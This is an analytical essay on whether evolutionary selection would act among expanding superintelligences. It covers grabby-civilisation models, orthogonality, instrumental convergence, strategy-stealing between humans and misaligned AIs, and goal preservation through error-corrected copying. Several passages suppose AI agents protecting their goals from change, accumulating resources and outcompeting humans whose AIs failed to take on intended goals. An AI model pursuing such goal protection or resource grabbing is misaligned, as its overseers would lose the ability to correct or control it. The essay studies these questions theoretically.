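One of two weak points in the argument for convergence is that a frontier advances more slowly than its spacecraft if they stop along the way. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) describes a civilisation that stops at local resources, develops them for a time and then uses them to travel further. Suppose two agents both fly at 0.99 of light speed between stars ten light years apart. If one needs a year at each stop to build the next probes and the other needs ten, their frontiers advance at about 0.90 and 0.50 of light speed, and the first fills about six times the volume in the same time. Differences in industrial design could therefore matter a great deal among neighbouring stars, but the nine extra years would make no noticeable difference between galaxies a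 million light years apart.

The other weak point is the assumption that a small difference in capacity produces a small difference in success, which is true when agents race to claim empty space but not necessarily when they fight. Suppose an attacker is 1% stronger than a defender, and its chance of winning is 1.01ᵐ/(1.01ᵐ + 1), where m expresses how decisive strength is. If m is 1, the attacker wins 50.2% of the time. If m is 100, it wins 73% of the time, and if m is 1,000 it practically always wins. Nobody knows which value would describe a war between superintelligences. Convergence in capacity is therefore enough to support premise A if agents expand without fighting, but if they fight, it must also be true that a small advantage in strength has little effect on who wins.

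### Reasons for lasting differences

Some designs may be too hard to find. A machine that involves 300 independent yes-or-no choices has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible versions, more than there are atoms in the visible universe. No agent could test them all. Agents that started their searches in different places might settle on different versions, and none could be sure that it had the best one. Their machines might still perform about equally well, because the best engine may be only slightly better than the best one that a thorough search is likely to find. If engines already reach nearly the speed of light, the remaining difference in speed must be small.

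An agent that did find something much better could keep it secret. Rivals might still discover it for themselves, in which case secrecy only delays them, and a delay matters less the longer the competition lasts. An agent that waited a million years at the start of a five-billion-year expansion, until it had worked out how to build its rival's engine, would end up with about 0.06% less volume.

On a single planet, a far shorter delay could matter more. Suppose two superintelligences built by the same civilisation both double their resources every year until they run out of material. One that starts a year earlier will hold two thirds of the total at the end, and one that starts two years earlier will hold 80%. Differences in design also matter more while growth is exponential. By the time its rival has doubled 40 times, an agent that grows 1% faster will have doubled 40.4 times and will hold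 32% more resources.

Territory and allies can keep agents unequal even if their designs are identical. One superintelligence might take over its builders' large data centres and power stations, along with the protection of a powerful government, while another starts with a few rented machines. An agent can use research to reproduce a rival's engine, but not to obtain the stars or power stations the rival occupies. Alliances are also hard to duplicate, because a partner that has promised to defend one agent may be unable to defend that agent's enemy.

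Several solutions may also be equally good. For example, two engines could work on different principles but reach the same speed. The population would then vary in design but not in fitness, so selection could not favour either engine. New surroundings could change this. Resistance to an inhibitor made no difference to the fitness of Spiegelman's RNA molecules until the inhibitor was present. Similarly, if one engine needed a fuel that was scarce in some galaxies, its owner would fall behind on reaching them.

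These reasons count against premise A to different degrees. Hard searches and secrecy could make agents differ in capacity itself, but the differences would probably be small or temporary among agents that have had millions of years to work on the problem. Agents with different but equally good solutions succeed equally until conditions change. Territory, allies and starting dates could make some agents much more successful than others, but they are part of an agent's circumstances rather than its design.

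### The grabby civilisations model

The model by Hanson and colleagues gives an idea of how widely starting dates might vary. They call a civilisation "grabby" if it expands at the same speed as all others of its kind, visibly changes the regions it controls, and lasts unless another grabby civilisation displaces it. New ones arise at random places, but only in regions that no grabby civilisation has yet reached. The model has three parameters:

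- The power n determines how steeply the chance of a new civilisation rises with time. The chance that one has arisen in a given region by time t is proportional to tⁿ. With n = 6, doubling the time multiplies the chance by 64.
- The timescale k determines how soon such civilisations become common.
- The speed s is the speed at which they all expand.

Hanson and colleagues estimate the power n from the history of life on Earth. They use a model that Brandon Carter introduced in 1983, in which intelligent life requires several "hard steps", each of which would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. On the rare planets where every step happens in time, the steps are on average evenly spaced. Earth has a habitable period of about 5.4 billion years, with about 1.1 billion remaining, which suggests roughly four steps. Life appeared about 0.4 billion years after Earth became habitable,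 which suggests twelve or thirteen. The paper uses 6 as its middle value for n and 3 to 12 as the plausible range.

The model's timescale comes from treating humanity's present date as a random draw from the dates at which grabby civilisations arise. Its expansion speed comes from the fact that astronomers see no such civilisations, even though in the model they already control 40% to 50% of the universe. If they expanded slowly, many of their regions would look enormous in the sky. If they expand at close to light speed, the first light from a region arrives only shortly before its frontier, so anyone who could see them would probably already be inside one. The model therefore implies that they expand at more than half the speed of light.

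On these estimates, each grabby civilisation eventually controls between 10⁵ and 3 × 10⁷ galaxies, and humanity's descendants might meet one in 200 million to two billion years. The paper counts about 7 × 10⁷ galaxies per cubic gigaparsec, a cube about 3.3 billion light years on each side. Dividing that count by the number of galaxies per civilisation gives between two and 700 civilisations per cube, so typical neighbours would be roughly 370 million to 2.5 billion light years apart.

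The authors report these figures for two sets of parameters, with all times in billions of years:

| | n = 6, half of light speed | n = 12, three quarters of light speed |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest 1% arise before | 9.0 | 10.2 |
| Middle half arise between | 15.3 and 21.2 | 13.5 and 16.0 |
| Middle half first meet a neighbour after | 0.5 to 2.2 | 0.2 to 0.9 |

The first two rows count from the Big Bang, 13.8 billion years ago, and the last row counts from a civilisation's own origin. Part of the spread in origin dates comes from uncertainty about the timescale, because the estimates average over many possible positions for humanity in the order of arrival. The dates would be closer together within any one universe.

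Hanson and colleagues' model assumes that all civilisations expand at the same speed, so it is not evidence that speeds converge. Any inequality in the civilisations' final size comes from when and where they arose. In the simulations, the earliest tend to end up with the largest volumes, and later ones fill the gaps between them. Hanson and colleagues concede that real speeds might vary with the local distribution of resources and obstacles.

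One of their reasons for expecting frontiers to expand at a common speed also complicates the use of premise A against selection. They cite pressure to expand faster, and write that colonisation on Earth has often selected for behaviour that encourages more colonisation. If all frontiers move at the same speed because selection has already eliminated the slow ones, then selection produced that common speed, and it would be odd to cite it as proof that selection cannot occur.

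Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, objects to the model's reliance on hard steps, an idea that Mills and colleagues challenged in 2025. His own model gives every galaxy the same constant chance per year of producing a self-spreading technology, and no chance before a chosen start date. If that date is 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, frontiers moving at a tenth of light speed would have filled half the universe by now even if only one galaxy in a million had produced such a technology. Near light speed, one in a billion would be enough, because the volume a frontier fills grows with the cube of its speed.

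Timing matters more for premise A without the hard-steps assumption. Hanson and colleagues found that origin dates are closer together when the power n is higher, and a constant chance per year corresponds to n = 1, the lowest power they considered. If Kipping is right to avoid the assumption, starting dates may vary even more than the table suggests.

The other criticism, made in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026), is that expanding civilisations might not be conspicuous. A survey called G-HAT looked for galaxies that give off most of their starlight as waste heat and found no obvious cases, but it could have missed a civilisation that used energy sparingly. Hanson and colleagues accept that if the signs of expansion are subtle, we can no longer infer from an empty-looking sky how fast such civilisations move. Their speeds could then be well below the limit,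 with more room to differ, which weakens the case for convergence.

### Design against timing in two expanding spheres

A simple calculation compares the effect of a better design with that of an earlier start. Suppose each of two agents expands evenly in all directions, and ignore both collisions and the expansion of the universe. Each agent fills a sphere of volume

V = (4/3)π(vt)³

where v is its speed and t is the time since it started. Speed and time enter the formula in the same way, so a 1% difference in either has the same effect.

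If two agents start expanding at the same time, one at 0.999 of light speed and the other at 0.99, the faster one fills about 2.75% more volume, because (0.999/0.99)³ is about 1.0275. If they expand at the same speed but one has been expanding for five billion years and the other for four, the older one fills about 95% more, because (5/4)³ is about 1.95. An agent with the slower design and the billion-year head start still fills 90% more volume than its faster rival. Over five billion years, the faster design makes up for a head start of only about 45 million years.

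In the table above, the origin dates of the middle half of civilisations are spread over a period of between 2.6 and six billion years. Even if uncertainty accounts for nine tenths of the smaller figure, the remaining 260 million years are nearly six times the head start that the faster design could overcome. Luck in timing could therefore easily matter more than design, since a superintelligence has no influence on when a suitable planet formed or how quickly life evolved on it. On a single planet, an early start may depend less on luck, because builders who skip safety checks could finish first.

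The advantage of an early start fades as long as both spheres keep growing. When the spheres are 50 and 49 billion years old, the older one is only 6% larger, while the faster design's advantage is still 2.75%. Neither advantage compounds, because the interior of a sphere adds nothing to its growth. Metzger's comparison with compound interest therefore fits exponential growth on a planet much better than expansion through space. During exponential growth, a head start gives a constant proportional lead, and a faster growth rate gives a lead that increases with every doubling.

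Collisions and cosmic expansion both help the early starter. In the model of Hanson and colleagues, most civilisations meet a neighbour within about two billion years. If each then keeps what it has, the early starter's advantage becomes permanent before it can fade. Kipping shows that early frontiers also reach disproportionately far in an expanding universe, because they cross the space between galaxies before it has stretched. Under his formula for a universe that contains only matter, an agent that has been expanding for the last five billion years fills about 115% more space than one that has been expanding for the last four billion, compared with 95% more if the universe were not expanding.

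Luck in timing matters less as the number of agents grows. Suppose each agent is equally likely to have started four or five billion years ago, and half of the agents have the faster design. With one agent of each design, timing can easily give either agent two thirds of the total. With 100 of each, luck typically moves a design's share by about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 0.7 points for the difference in speed. Beyond about 280 of each, the difference in speed has the larger effect. If civilisations are spaced as Hanson and colleagues estimate, many regions contain few enough of them for luck to matter more than speed, even if the faster design gains a slightly larger share across the universe as a whole.

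### Inherited territory as a trait or as wealth

Territory resembles a heritable trait as long as an agent's colonies stay in the same region, because they inherit it and it can help them expand. This seems to satisfy Lewontin's third principle, which requires only that parents and offspring have similar success. If colonies in a region full of stars grow quickly and found their own colonies nearby, those will tend to grow quickly too. Colonies founded outside the region lose this advantage, but they would still benefit from an inherited trait such as a better engine. Success due to location is also less intrinsic in Godfrey-Smith's sense, and so less typical of Darwinian selection.

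Biologists separate inherited traits from effects of the environment by raising organisms from different places under the same conditions. The earlier swap of two agents between the rich and near-empty regions is the same kind of test, and starting dates can be swapped too. In the five-against-four example, whichever agent started earlier would get the larger share, since the agents are otherwise identical.

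Relative growth gives the same answer. If both spheres grow for another billion years, to ages of six and five billion, the older one grows by a factor of 1.73 and the younger one by 1.95. The older agent still holds more territory because it started earlier, but its share falls from 66% to 63%. Measured by relative growth, it is the less fit of the two.

Wealth would behave more like a trait if larger holdings grew at a higher percentage rate than smaller ones. Suppose, for example, that agents can use territory to conquer more. If every agent's territory grows by 10% per round, their shares stay the same, even if they started unequal. If the older agent's larger size raises its growth rate to 11%, its share rises from 66% to 68% in ten rounds and keeps rising. Successors that inherit the territory also inherit the higher growth rate. But any agent that acquired the same territory would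 grow at that rate, so the process would favour size rather than any particular design or preference.

Inherited territory is therefore better treated as wealth, unless size itself speeds up growth. Premise A may be roughly right about the designs of mature agents that expand without fighting, but their holdings could still be very unequal. In that case, the agents that started early would use most of the resources in their regions according to their own preferences, even if no agent had a better design.

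## Whether differences in preferences would change who gains resources

Early starters may hold most of their regions regardless of their preferences, but preferences could also affect how much an agent gains. Premise B is that they have no such effect. If it is true, superintelligences could have very different preferences without selection acting on those preferences.

### How varied preferences would be at the start

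Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any ultimate goal. A superintelligence could want to relieve suffering, prove theorems or fill its galaxy with paperclips. More intelligence would make it better at the task without making it reconsider the goal, contrary to what Yudkowsky believed in 1998. The thesis concerns which minds are possible, so it allows for a wide range of preferences but does not show that anyone would build agents with such varied preferences.

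Separate origins would widen the range of preferences in practice, because civilisations on different planets have different biology and histories. Failed attempts to set an AI's goals would widen it further. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum describes how these influences might combine, starting from the assumption that all possible preferences are equally likely. Biological evolution favours preferences that help organisms reproduce. Cultural evolution then changes the mix in ways that are harder to predict, and civilisations with self-destructive preferences disappear. But if a civilisation builds a superintelligence and fails to control what it wants, this partly reverses the narrowing, because the goals of such AIs may be almost as varied as the preferences at the start. How varied they are depends on how many civilisations fail and how far they miss their intended goals.

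A review on the same forum makes the case for a narrower range. It concerns the "shapers" of space-faring civilisations, meaning the smallest group of people whose characteristics provide 80% of the predictive power that the characteristics of their whole civilisation would provide. On Earth they might be the ten most influential people in AI if development is centralised, or the top ten thousand if it is not. The review argues that shapers everywhere are the winners of seven races, in each of which the winner takes nearly everything:

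1. Between kinds of chemistry, where life based on carbon and water probably appears first and most often.
2. Between planets, where very small ones lose their atmospheres and very large ones may be too stormy for complex life.
3. Between species, where large-brained social animals that can grasp objects have the advantage.
4. Between regions, where farming, energy and trade routes help some populations grow early.
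5. Between states, where economic and political freedom tends to go with technical progress.
6. Between companies, where the first to sell digital products on a large scale can invest most in AI.
7. Between individuals competing to influence the first superintelligences.

The review adds that intelligent species may evolve similar moral habits, because cooperation solves similar problems everywhere. Relatives help each other, neighbours trade favours, and a good reputation attracts help from strangers. War, exhausted resources and declining intelligence might also remove some civilisations, though according to the review these filters are probably much weaker than the races.

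It is hard to say how much these races would narrow the range of preferences. According to the review, some may be mild and remove only a quarter, a half or three quarters of the competitors. If each of the seven races removed three quarters, one type in 16,384 would remain, which amounts to 14 bits of selection. A set of preferences with 100 independent yes-or-no features has about 10³⁰ possible versions, and 14 bits of selection would leave about 10²⁶. Winner-take-all races would remove far more.

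A more serious difficulty is that the races mostly select for competence and drive. According to the review, the winners are likely to be clever, wealthy, cooperative at work and eager for influence, but these traits are weak evidence of what they would do with a galaxy. Builders also pass on their characteristics to an AI only if they manage to give it the goals they intend. A race might therefore make AIs less alike even as it makes their builders more alike, because it leaves less time to get the goals right.

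The review's main conclusion is that we know too little to expect humanity's descendants to produce more or less value, on average, than other civilisations. That could be true even if the civilisations differed enormously, just as two lottery tickets have the same expected prize although only one of them wins. But selection acts on the actual differences. If control of AI goals often fails, these differences are probably large, and premise B has to rest on the claim that they do not affect success.

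### Why different goals recommend the same first step

That claim draws on the idea of instrumental convergence, which Bostrom and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro developed. Agents with very different ultimate goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in existence, protecting their goals from change and acquiring resources. For example, an agent could use a star's energy to prove theorems or to make paperclips. It could put off proving theorems for a billion years, but if it delays expanding, rivals will take the empty star systems. An agent with almost any long-term goal therefore has reason to take as much as possible first.

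If every agent followed that advice equally well, preferences could vary as much as the orthogonality thesis allows and all agents would still have the same fitness, so the covariance in the Price equation would be zero. But the advice suits only agents that care about the distant future, always prefer more resources, and don't object to anything the expansion involves. For example, an agent that only wants to enjoy the next hundred years has no reason to spend resources on a voyage that takes a million years.

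Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, applied similar reasoning to competition between humans and AI systems whose goals their builders did not intend. The name comes from a game theory argument that the second player in noughts and crosses, where an extra move never hurts, cannot have a strategy that always wins. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy, and both players would win, which is impossible. The assumption is that for any strategy such an AI might use to influence the long-run future, a human group of similar size has a comparable strategy that would gain it about as much "flexible influence", meaning influence it can later use for any purpose. The equivalent for superintelligences would be that an agent can copy any rival's plan for expansion and use the resources it gains for its own goals.

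Christiano offered this as a premise for other arguments and was interested in how it could fail. He thought the most obvious failure was that humans may be unable to build AIs that work for them. He also worried that people would hand their resources to an AI with the wrong goals because it seemed like a good idea at the time. Wei Dai, who writes on AI safety, added that people may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. In a later discussion, another researcher said that humans might have to live in bunkers and limit what they read to protect themselves from disease and manipulation. These problems come from human limitations, so they would matter much less between two superintelligences.

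Differences in what agents care about are harder to dismiss. Christiano accepts that those who care less about the long term will have less influence on it, but he calls this a one-time advantage for their rivals. Suppose two groups have equal resources and one spends half of its resources on the present. That group then holds a third of what remains, and its share stays the same if both groups invest everything from then on. Dai thought this too glib. He wrote that even a single loss could eliminate much of the universe's potential value, and he was not sure that there would be only one.

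The later discussion also includes a game in which one player cannot profitably copy the other. Either A wins, B wins, or both lose. B cares only about its own victory, which it values at 3. A also values its own victory at 3, but it values B's victory at 2. A moves first and can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives it a 60% chance of winning and otherwise makes both players lose. If A passes, B has the same options, and if both pass, each wins half the time. B would press the button, because 60% of 3 is 1.8 and passing is worth only 1.5. A therefore expects 1.8 from pressing, 1.2 from passing, and 2 from surrendering, so it surrenders.

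The players have the same moves and the same odds, yet B wins with certainty because A cares about what happens if it loses. This goes against premise B, although the result depends on how much A values B's victory. If that value were anything below 1.8, A would press the button. Agents with unrelated goals would probably value each other's victories at close to zero, so the agents most at risk of losing this way are those that are partly satisfied by a rival's success or especially dislike destruction.

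### What it costs to carry a purpose

In 2012, Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term future, estimated how much a civilisation would lose by having a purpose beyond expansion. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that begin to settle an empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to turn star systems into large numbers of happy lives, and the Locusts want only to spread. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians could expand almost exactly as fast as the Locusts, because they could delay producing any happiness until they had reached the furthest accessible galaxies.

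In the meantime, the Eudaimonians' probes would need only some extra instructions. Any self-copying probe has to carry an AI, star maps and a technical library, and an order to create happy lives, or to obey later messages from home, might add a billionth to that data. The data might be a small part of the probe's mass. Shulman guessed that the instructions could slow the probe by as little as a trillionth. At that rate, after the Locusts had travelled ten billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind, or about four days.

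A trillionth would still be decisive if the race went on long enough, because faster probes would eventually surround the slower ones. Suppose the two civilisations start d light years apart, the faster one travels k times as fast, and its probes can fly past stars that its rival holds. On the far side of the slower civilisation's home, the faster one has to travel x + d light years to reach a star that is x light years from that home. Both arrive together when x + d = kx. The slower civilisation can therefore claim nothing further away than

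x = d/(k − 1)

If the Locusts and the Eudaimonians start ten light years apart and the Locusts expand a trillionth faster, the Locusts would have to expand ten trillion light years to surround the Eudaimonians. Shulman points out that the expansion of the universe puts everything beyond a few billion light years out of reach, so the Locusts would run out of galaxies long before then.

The formula also shows how much room for error his guess leaves. A speed difference of a billionth would reduce the limit to ten billion light years, near the edge of what is reachable, and a difference of 1% would reduce it to a thousand light years. But a billionth is a delay of only ten years over ten billion, which a few damaged probes or detours around dust could outweigh. A greater starting distance gives the slower civilisation more protection. If the two begin a billion light years apart, one must be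 about 10% faster to confine the other to ten billion light years. Small slowdowns of this kind therefore threaten agents built by the same civilisation much more than agents built by different ones.

Robin Hanson replied to Shulman that the plan works if patient agents control a large part of the frontier at the start, but that it takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Another reply was that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human who has it. A more sceptical reader added that no probe's goals may change in a way that lets it spread faster, that settlers must be able to defend what they have taken, and that someone must build such probes in the first place. Shulman was not much worried about the last condition, since he thought few people would make sacrifices to launch machines that did nothing but multiply.

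In a July 2025 talk, *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith looked for disadvantages that good values might have against "locust-like" ones even after people have learned to control what AIs want. A commenter guessed that locusts racing without restraint would destroy about 20% of the future's value on average, and thought serious countermeasures would be necessary if defence in space turned out to be difficult. The 20% measures lost value, whereas Shulman's figure of a trillionth measures how far one side falls behind. Value could be lost even if both sides kept equal shares, because they could waste resources competing for them.

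### The Grabby Values Selection Thesis

Shulman's Eudaimonians can postpone everything that distinguishes them from the Locusts, but agents with other preferences may be unable to do this. In *What values will control the Future?*, a series of forum posts, Jim Buhler (2023) defends what he calls the Grabby Values Selection Thesis. He argues that some preferences encourage expansion more than others, and that agents with those preferences will, other things being equal, expand more. Such preferences should therefore be more common among the most powerful civilisations and AIs than among civilisations and AIs in general.

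The first premise, that differences in preferences would change who gains resources, is hard to deny. Buhler compares agents that value spreading for its own sake with agents that would hate to cause something like pollution in space. He later applies the thesis to suffering, arguing that agents afraid of causing it would expand more cautiously than agents that do not care. Agents would have to exercise this caution while they expand, whereas they could wait until afterward to create happy lives.

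The second premise depends on the words "other things being equal". Instrumental convergence implies that an agent that doesn't value expansion for its own sake will still expand if it needs resources. Buhler accepts that some differences in preferences, including those between Shulman's two civilisations, might therefore have little effect on who gains resources. He regards instrumental convergence itself as trivially true but is unsure how strong its effect would be. The premise could also fail if advanced civilisations all discovered the same moral truth and came to want the same things. He thinks this unlikely, partly because nothing guarantees that agents who accept the truth will compete well against agents who ignore it.

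Buhler also expects far more selection within civilisations than between them. Many groups within a civilisation could compete before any of them permanently fixed its successors' values, but if one set of values became permanent early, only competition between civilisations would remain. He expects strong selection within civilisations because advanced AI could speed it up and because people today may have an unusual freedom to believe and value almost anything. Hanson has called this a "dream time", and later competitors could lose that freedom.

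One reader objected that selection for such values needs many diverse agents competing over a long period, with the successful ones gaining influence or reproducing more. The reader expected the effect to be extremely weak between civilisations and fairly weak within them. Humanity provides only one example, but the people trying hardest to control advanced AI seem only somewhat more expansionist than average. That tendency could reverse if the US government took over the projects.

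In reply, Buhler described an AI that stays under its creators' influence and serves several groups in proportion to their size. Some of its creators want only to expand, and others want to expand safely. If the groups race separately, those who want only to expand should win, just as he expects a laboratory that concentrates on capability to beat one that concentrates on safety. If the cautious group joins the other's project to make it safer, the project gradually pushes out those who slow it down. He added that present-day humans are weak evidence against the thesis, because nobody has started to race for space.

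Selection requires fewer agents than the objection implies. Two lineages are enough if one grows much faster, and in the previous examples a large change takes only ten or twenty rounds. The objection is more convincing when differences are small, because they then take many rounds to matter, and luck can hide them when there are few agents. Buhler's answer works only if people still influence what the AI wants. It does not apply to superintelligences with fixed preferences, so for them his thesis depends on competition between agents that already differ. Another reader doubted that such competition would have much effect between civilisations, since even a slightly expansionist one might travel at nearly the speed of light.

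### Preferences that would slow an agent down

A preference leads to continuing selection if it reduces growth in every round, but only to one-off sorting if it removes certain agents from competition, or causes them a single loss, and has no effect on those that remain.

Impatience can give more patient groups either a one-time advantage or one that compounds. Christiano's one-time advantage applies when a group spends heavily on the present and then invests like everyone else. The advantage compounds if the group keeps consuming more than others. Suppose two equal lineages would each double in every round, but one consumes 5% of its resources before investing each round. That lineage grows by a factor of 1.9 instead of 2, so the patient lineage holds about 63% of the total after ten rounds and 93% after fifty. *Should we expect the future to be good* makes a related point about human society,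 that unless someone makes their values permanent, a group can have much influence on the future only if it remains a large part of the population for a long time.

Impatience is less of a disadvantage in expansion through space than in growth on a planet. In space, an agent gains new resources only at the frontier, so it can consume most of what it holds in the interior without falling behind, provided it keeps the frontier adequately supplied. Selection against impatience would therefore be strongest in the early period of exponential growth.

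Differences in how easily agents are satisfied would mostly cause a single round of sorting. Imagine 100 agents with one galaxy each, of which 90 want no more and ten want as many as they can get. If each of the ten expands to 10,000 galaxies, together they hold 99.9% of the total. The 90 may be content, but their preferences now determine the use of only about 0.1% of the galaxies. The ten are equally ambitious, so selection cannot act further on this trait among them. Some modest agents could avoid this outcome by taking more than they wanted, for example to keep a dangerous rival away from their one galaxy.

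The effect of risk aversion depends on how many agents there are. Suppose a cautious agent's resources grow by half in every round, while a bold agent's triple with a probability of 60% and otherwise fall to zero. A bold agent has only a 0.6% chance of surviving ten rounds, so with one agent of each type, the cautious one nearly always wins. But if a thousand agents of each type start with one star system each and take their risks independently, about six bold agents survive, with 59,049 systems each, and together hold roughly 86% of all the systems. Selection therefore favours boldness in a large population as long as such gambles remain available.

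Instrumental convergence does little to stop differences in preferences from changing who gains resources. A cautious agent could copy a bold agent's strategy, but it would almost certainly die, and it does not consider the possible gain worth that risk. Given what it wants, an agent that gains little from a second galaxy is right to refuse to gamble its first, while an agent whose satisfaction rises in proportion to its holdings is right to accept the same gamble if it would have more on average.

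Whether a moral limit puts an agent at a disadvantage depends on what it rules out. In *An Argument for Why the Future May Be Good*, an anonymous participant claims that the most efficient solutions to problems do not seem to involve suffering. If so, an agent that refuses to cause suffering gives up nothing. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, the Center on Long-Term Risk raises the opposite worry, that advanced AIs might run enormous numbers of small internal programs similar enough to those behind pain in our own brains to count as suffering, and that profit and power could "take precedence over pity". Neither claim rests on evidence about the machines that superintelligences would build.

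A comment on Buhler's thesis suggests considering how many paths lead to the most advanced technology. If there are many, an agent can avoid the ones it objects to and still develop the technology. If every path includes a step that some agents refuse, those agents will go without it and may lose everything to others that took the step. That would be one-off sorting, and it could be severe even if the agents that refused were otherwise just as capable.

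Other moral limits repeatedly put an agent at a disadvantage. The earlier agent flies at 0.99 of light speed between stars ten light years apart and stops for a year at each. If a rival takes a second year at each star to check that it will do no harm, the less careful agent's frontier advances about 9% faster. If the agents began ten light years apart and probes could fly past occupied stars, the formula for surrounding a rival implies that the careful agent could spread at most about 111 light years before the other enclosed it. Between distant galaxies, the extra year would again make almost no difference.

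Attachment to one place puts an agent at a disadvantage whenever expansion uses up resources at home. The discussion of Christiano's assumption includes a model in which two agents each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. They use up part of their holdings to compete, and the second galaxy is divided in proportion to how much each uses. If they value old and new territory equally, each uses up half of what it has, and they end up with equal shares of a smaller total. If one of them instead values its home territory twice as highly as new territory, it uses up a ninth of a galaxy while its rival uses up two ninths, so it wins a third of the second galaxy. It ends up with 43% of what is left, although both agents had the same capacity and starting position.

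If an agent is attached only to its original home, its distant colonies can expand at full speed, so the loss mostly occurs once. The loss recurs if every colony becomes attached to its own star. An agent that refuses to leave home leaves the empty systems to any agent that does travel.

### Which traits cosmic selection would favour

These preferences all seem to put an agent at a disadvantage, but selection need not favour the most aggressive preferences. A philosophical critique of the grabby civilisations model, published by Cambridge University Press, considers the five traits that dominant civilisations have in the model: near-maximum speed, long life, visible changes to their regions, suppression of newcomers there, and a rate of origin that rises with a power of time. Speed and long life clearly help a civilisation fill more space, while the rate of origin is not something an agent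 could prefer.

The paper gives reasons to doubt that selection would favour visible changes. A civilisation that rebuilds its stars might attract rivals, show them where its resources are, and appear determined to keep everything for itself. To keep expanding after meeting others, it might do better to share territory and avoid provoking them. The paper conjectures that the strategies that fill the most space at least sometimes involve coexistence, because sharing can benefit both sides and trying to eliminate each other cannot. The same incentives might lead civilisations to tolerate new life in their regions. A moral limit on destroying others could then help an agent spread, although an agent without one could behave the same way for strategic reasons.

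The authors admit that all this is speculative, and they advise against confidence on both sides. The prediction that grabby civilisations will fill the universe combines five assumptions, so it is less likely than any of them alone. If each had an independent 80% chance of being true, all five would hold with a probability of about 33%, and at 50% each the figure would be about 3%. (These percentages are only illustrations, since nobody knows the real ones.)

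The paper also rejects the argument that, because humanity appeared early, grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe. It compares this with the Doomsday argument that humanity will probably die out soon, because otherwise we would be surprisingly early among all the humans who ever live. Both arguments depend on what we assume we knew before learning our place in history. If we had not known whether we belonged to a grabby civilisation, finding that we do not would be evidence against the prediction, because most observers in a universe full of such civilisations would belong to one.

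Selection might even act against ambition before expansion begins. The paper cites Carl Sagan and William Newman, who argued in 1983 that aggressive civilisations destroy themselves soon after they invent powerful enough weapons, so those able to settle a galaxy are the least likely to conquer it. This would sort civilisations only once, in favour of restraint. But it would have to remove nearly every aggressive civilisation, because a few that survived and expanded quickly could still fill far more space than many peaceful ones that stayed at home.

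## Whether preferences and designs would be inherited without change

If a preference for speed helps one lineage outgrow another, the advantage lasts only as long as the lineage's successors keep that preference. Premise C is that successors would keep it, because superintelligences would copy themselves without error. Exact copying keeps the existing differences between lineages fully heritable, so selection among the original types can continue. It prevents only cumulative selection on accidental changes, though sceptics about selection usually cite it as a reason evolution would stop.

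In an earlier example, one lineage doubles in each round while another multiplies by 1.8. If both copy exactly, the faster one holds more than 99% of the total after fifty rounds. If 5% of each lineage's successors are of the other type, the faster type levels off at about 70% and the slower type keeps about 30%, because copying errors keep producing more of the slower type.

Cumulative selection needs some copying errors to produce new types, but too many errors stop those types from spreading. If a new type doubles each round while its rivals multiply by 1.8, it can spread only if errors spoil fewer than 10% of its copies, because 2 × 0.9 is 1.8. Organisms have copied their DNA at error rates that allow cumulative selection for billions of years. A superintelligence could choose its own error rate, and it would have good reasons to choose one too low for cumulative selection.

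### Why an agent would protect its preferences

An agent uses its current preferences to decide whether to change itself. Suppose a superintelligence that wants to prove theorems could build a successor with twice its capacity that wanted to make paperclips. The successor would prove theorems only where they helped it make paperclips, so the present agent would see almost no value in the improvement. Founding a colony with altered preferences would be even worse, because the agent would be using its own resources to equip a rival. This is why instrumental convergence includes protecting goals as well as pursuing resources.

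An agent might still accept some risk to its preferences. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, a redesign that doubles its capacity is worthwhile as long as the successor is more than 50% likely to want the same things, but one that adds only 1% requires a likelihood above about 99%. The risks also accumulate over repeated redesigns. If each has a 99% chance of preserving the agent's preferences, the chance that they survive is about 90% after ten redesigns and about 37% after a hundred. An agent with a dangerous rival might take such risks early on, because it could lose everything by refusing an upgrade.

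Some agents would not want to protect their present preferences. One that cares only about the next hundred years has no reason to worry about what its distant successors want. Another might want to do whatever it concludes is best after further reflection. It would protect its method of reflection, but its successors could still end up wanting different things, even if every copy was perfect.

Agents would be less attached to their designs than to their preferences. A design such as an engine is only a means to an end, so a superintelligence would copy its best engine exactly until it found a better one, and then switch. Premise C is therefore more plausible for preferences than for designs, although nearly all changes to designs would be deliberate.

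### How error correction works

Suppose an agent stores a description of its preferences as digital data, and each act of copying changes any given bit with a probability p of one in a million. The agent can keep three copies and give each bit the value that at least two of them share. The result is wrong only if the same bit has changed in two or three copies:

3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹²

That is about three failures in a trillion. With five copies, a failure requires at least three to be wrong in the same place. There are ten ways to choose three copies out of five, so the chance is about 10p³, or one in 10¹⁷.

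The raw error rate in the example is a hundred times DNA's rate of one in a hundred million, and similar to the lowest rates that the essay *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’* gives for the simplest replicators, such as RNA viruses. A vote over three copies makes the agent's error rate about 3,000 times lower than DNA's, and a vote over five makes it about a billion times lower.

A longer description has more bits that can go wrong. The table assumes a description of a billion bits (125 megabytes) and an agent that founds 100 billion colonies, roughly one for every star in the Galaxy, copying the description once for each.

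| Copies compared | Chance of error per bit | Chance of any error in one description | Colonies with a damaged description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ | Practically certain | Practically all |
| 3 | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 0.3% | 300 million |
| 5 | 10⁻¹⁷ | 1 in 100 million | 1,000 |
| 7 | 3.5 × 10⁻²³ | 1 in 29 trillion | Very probably none |

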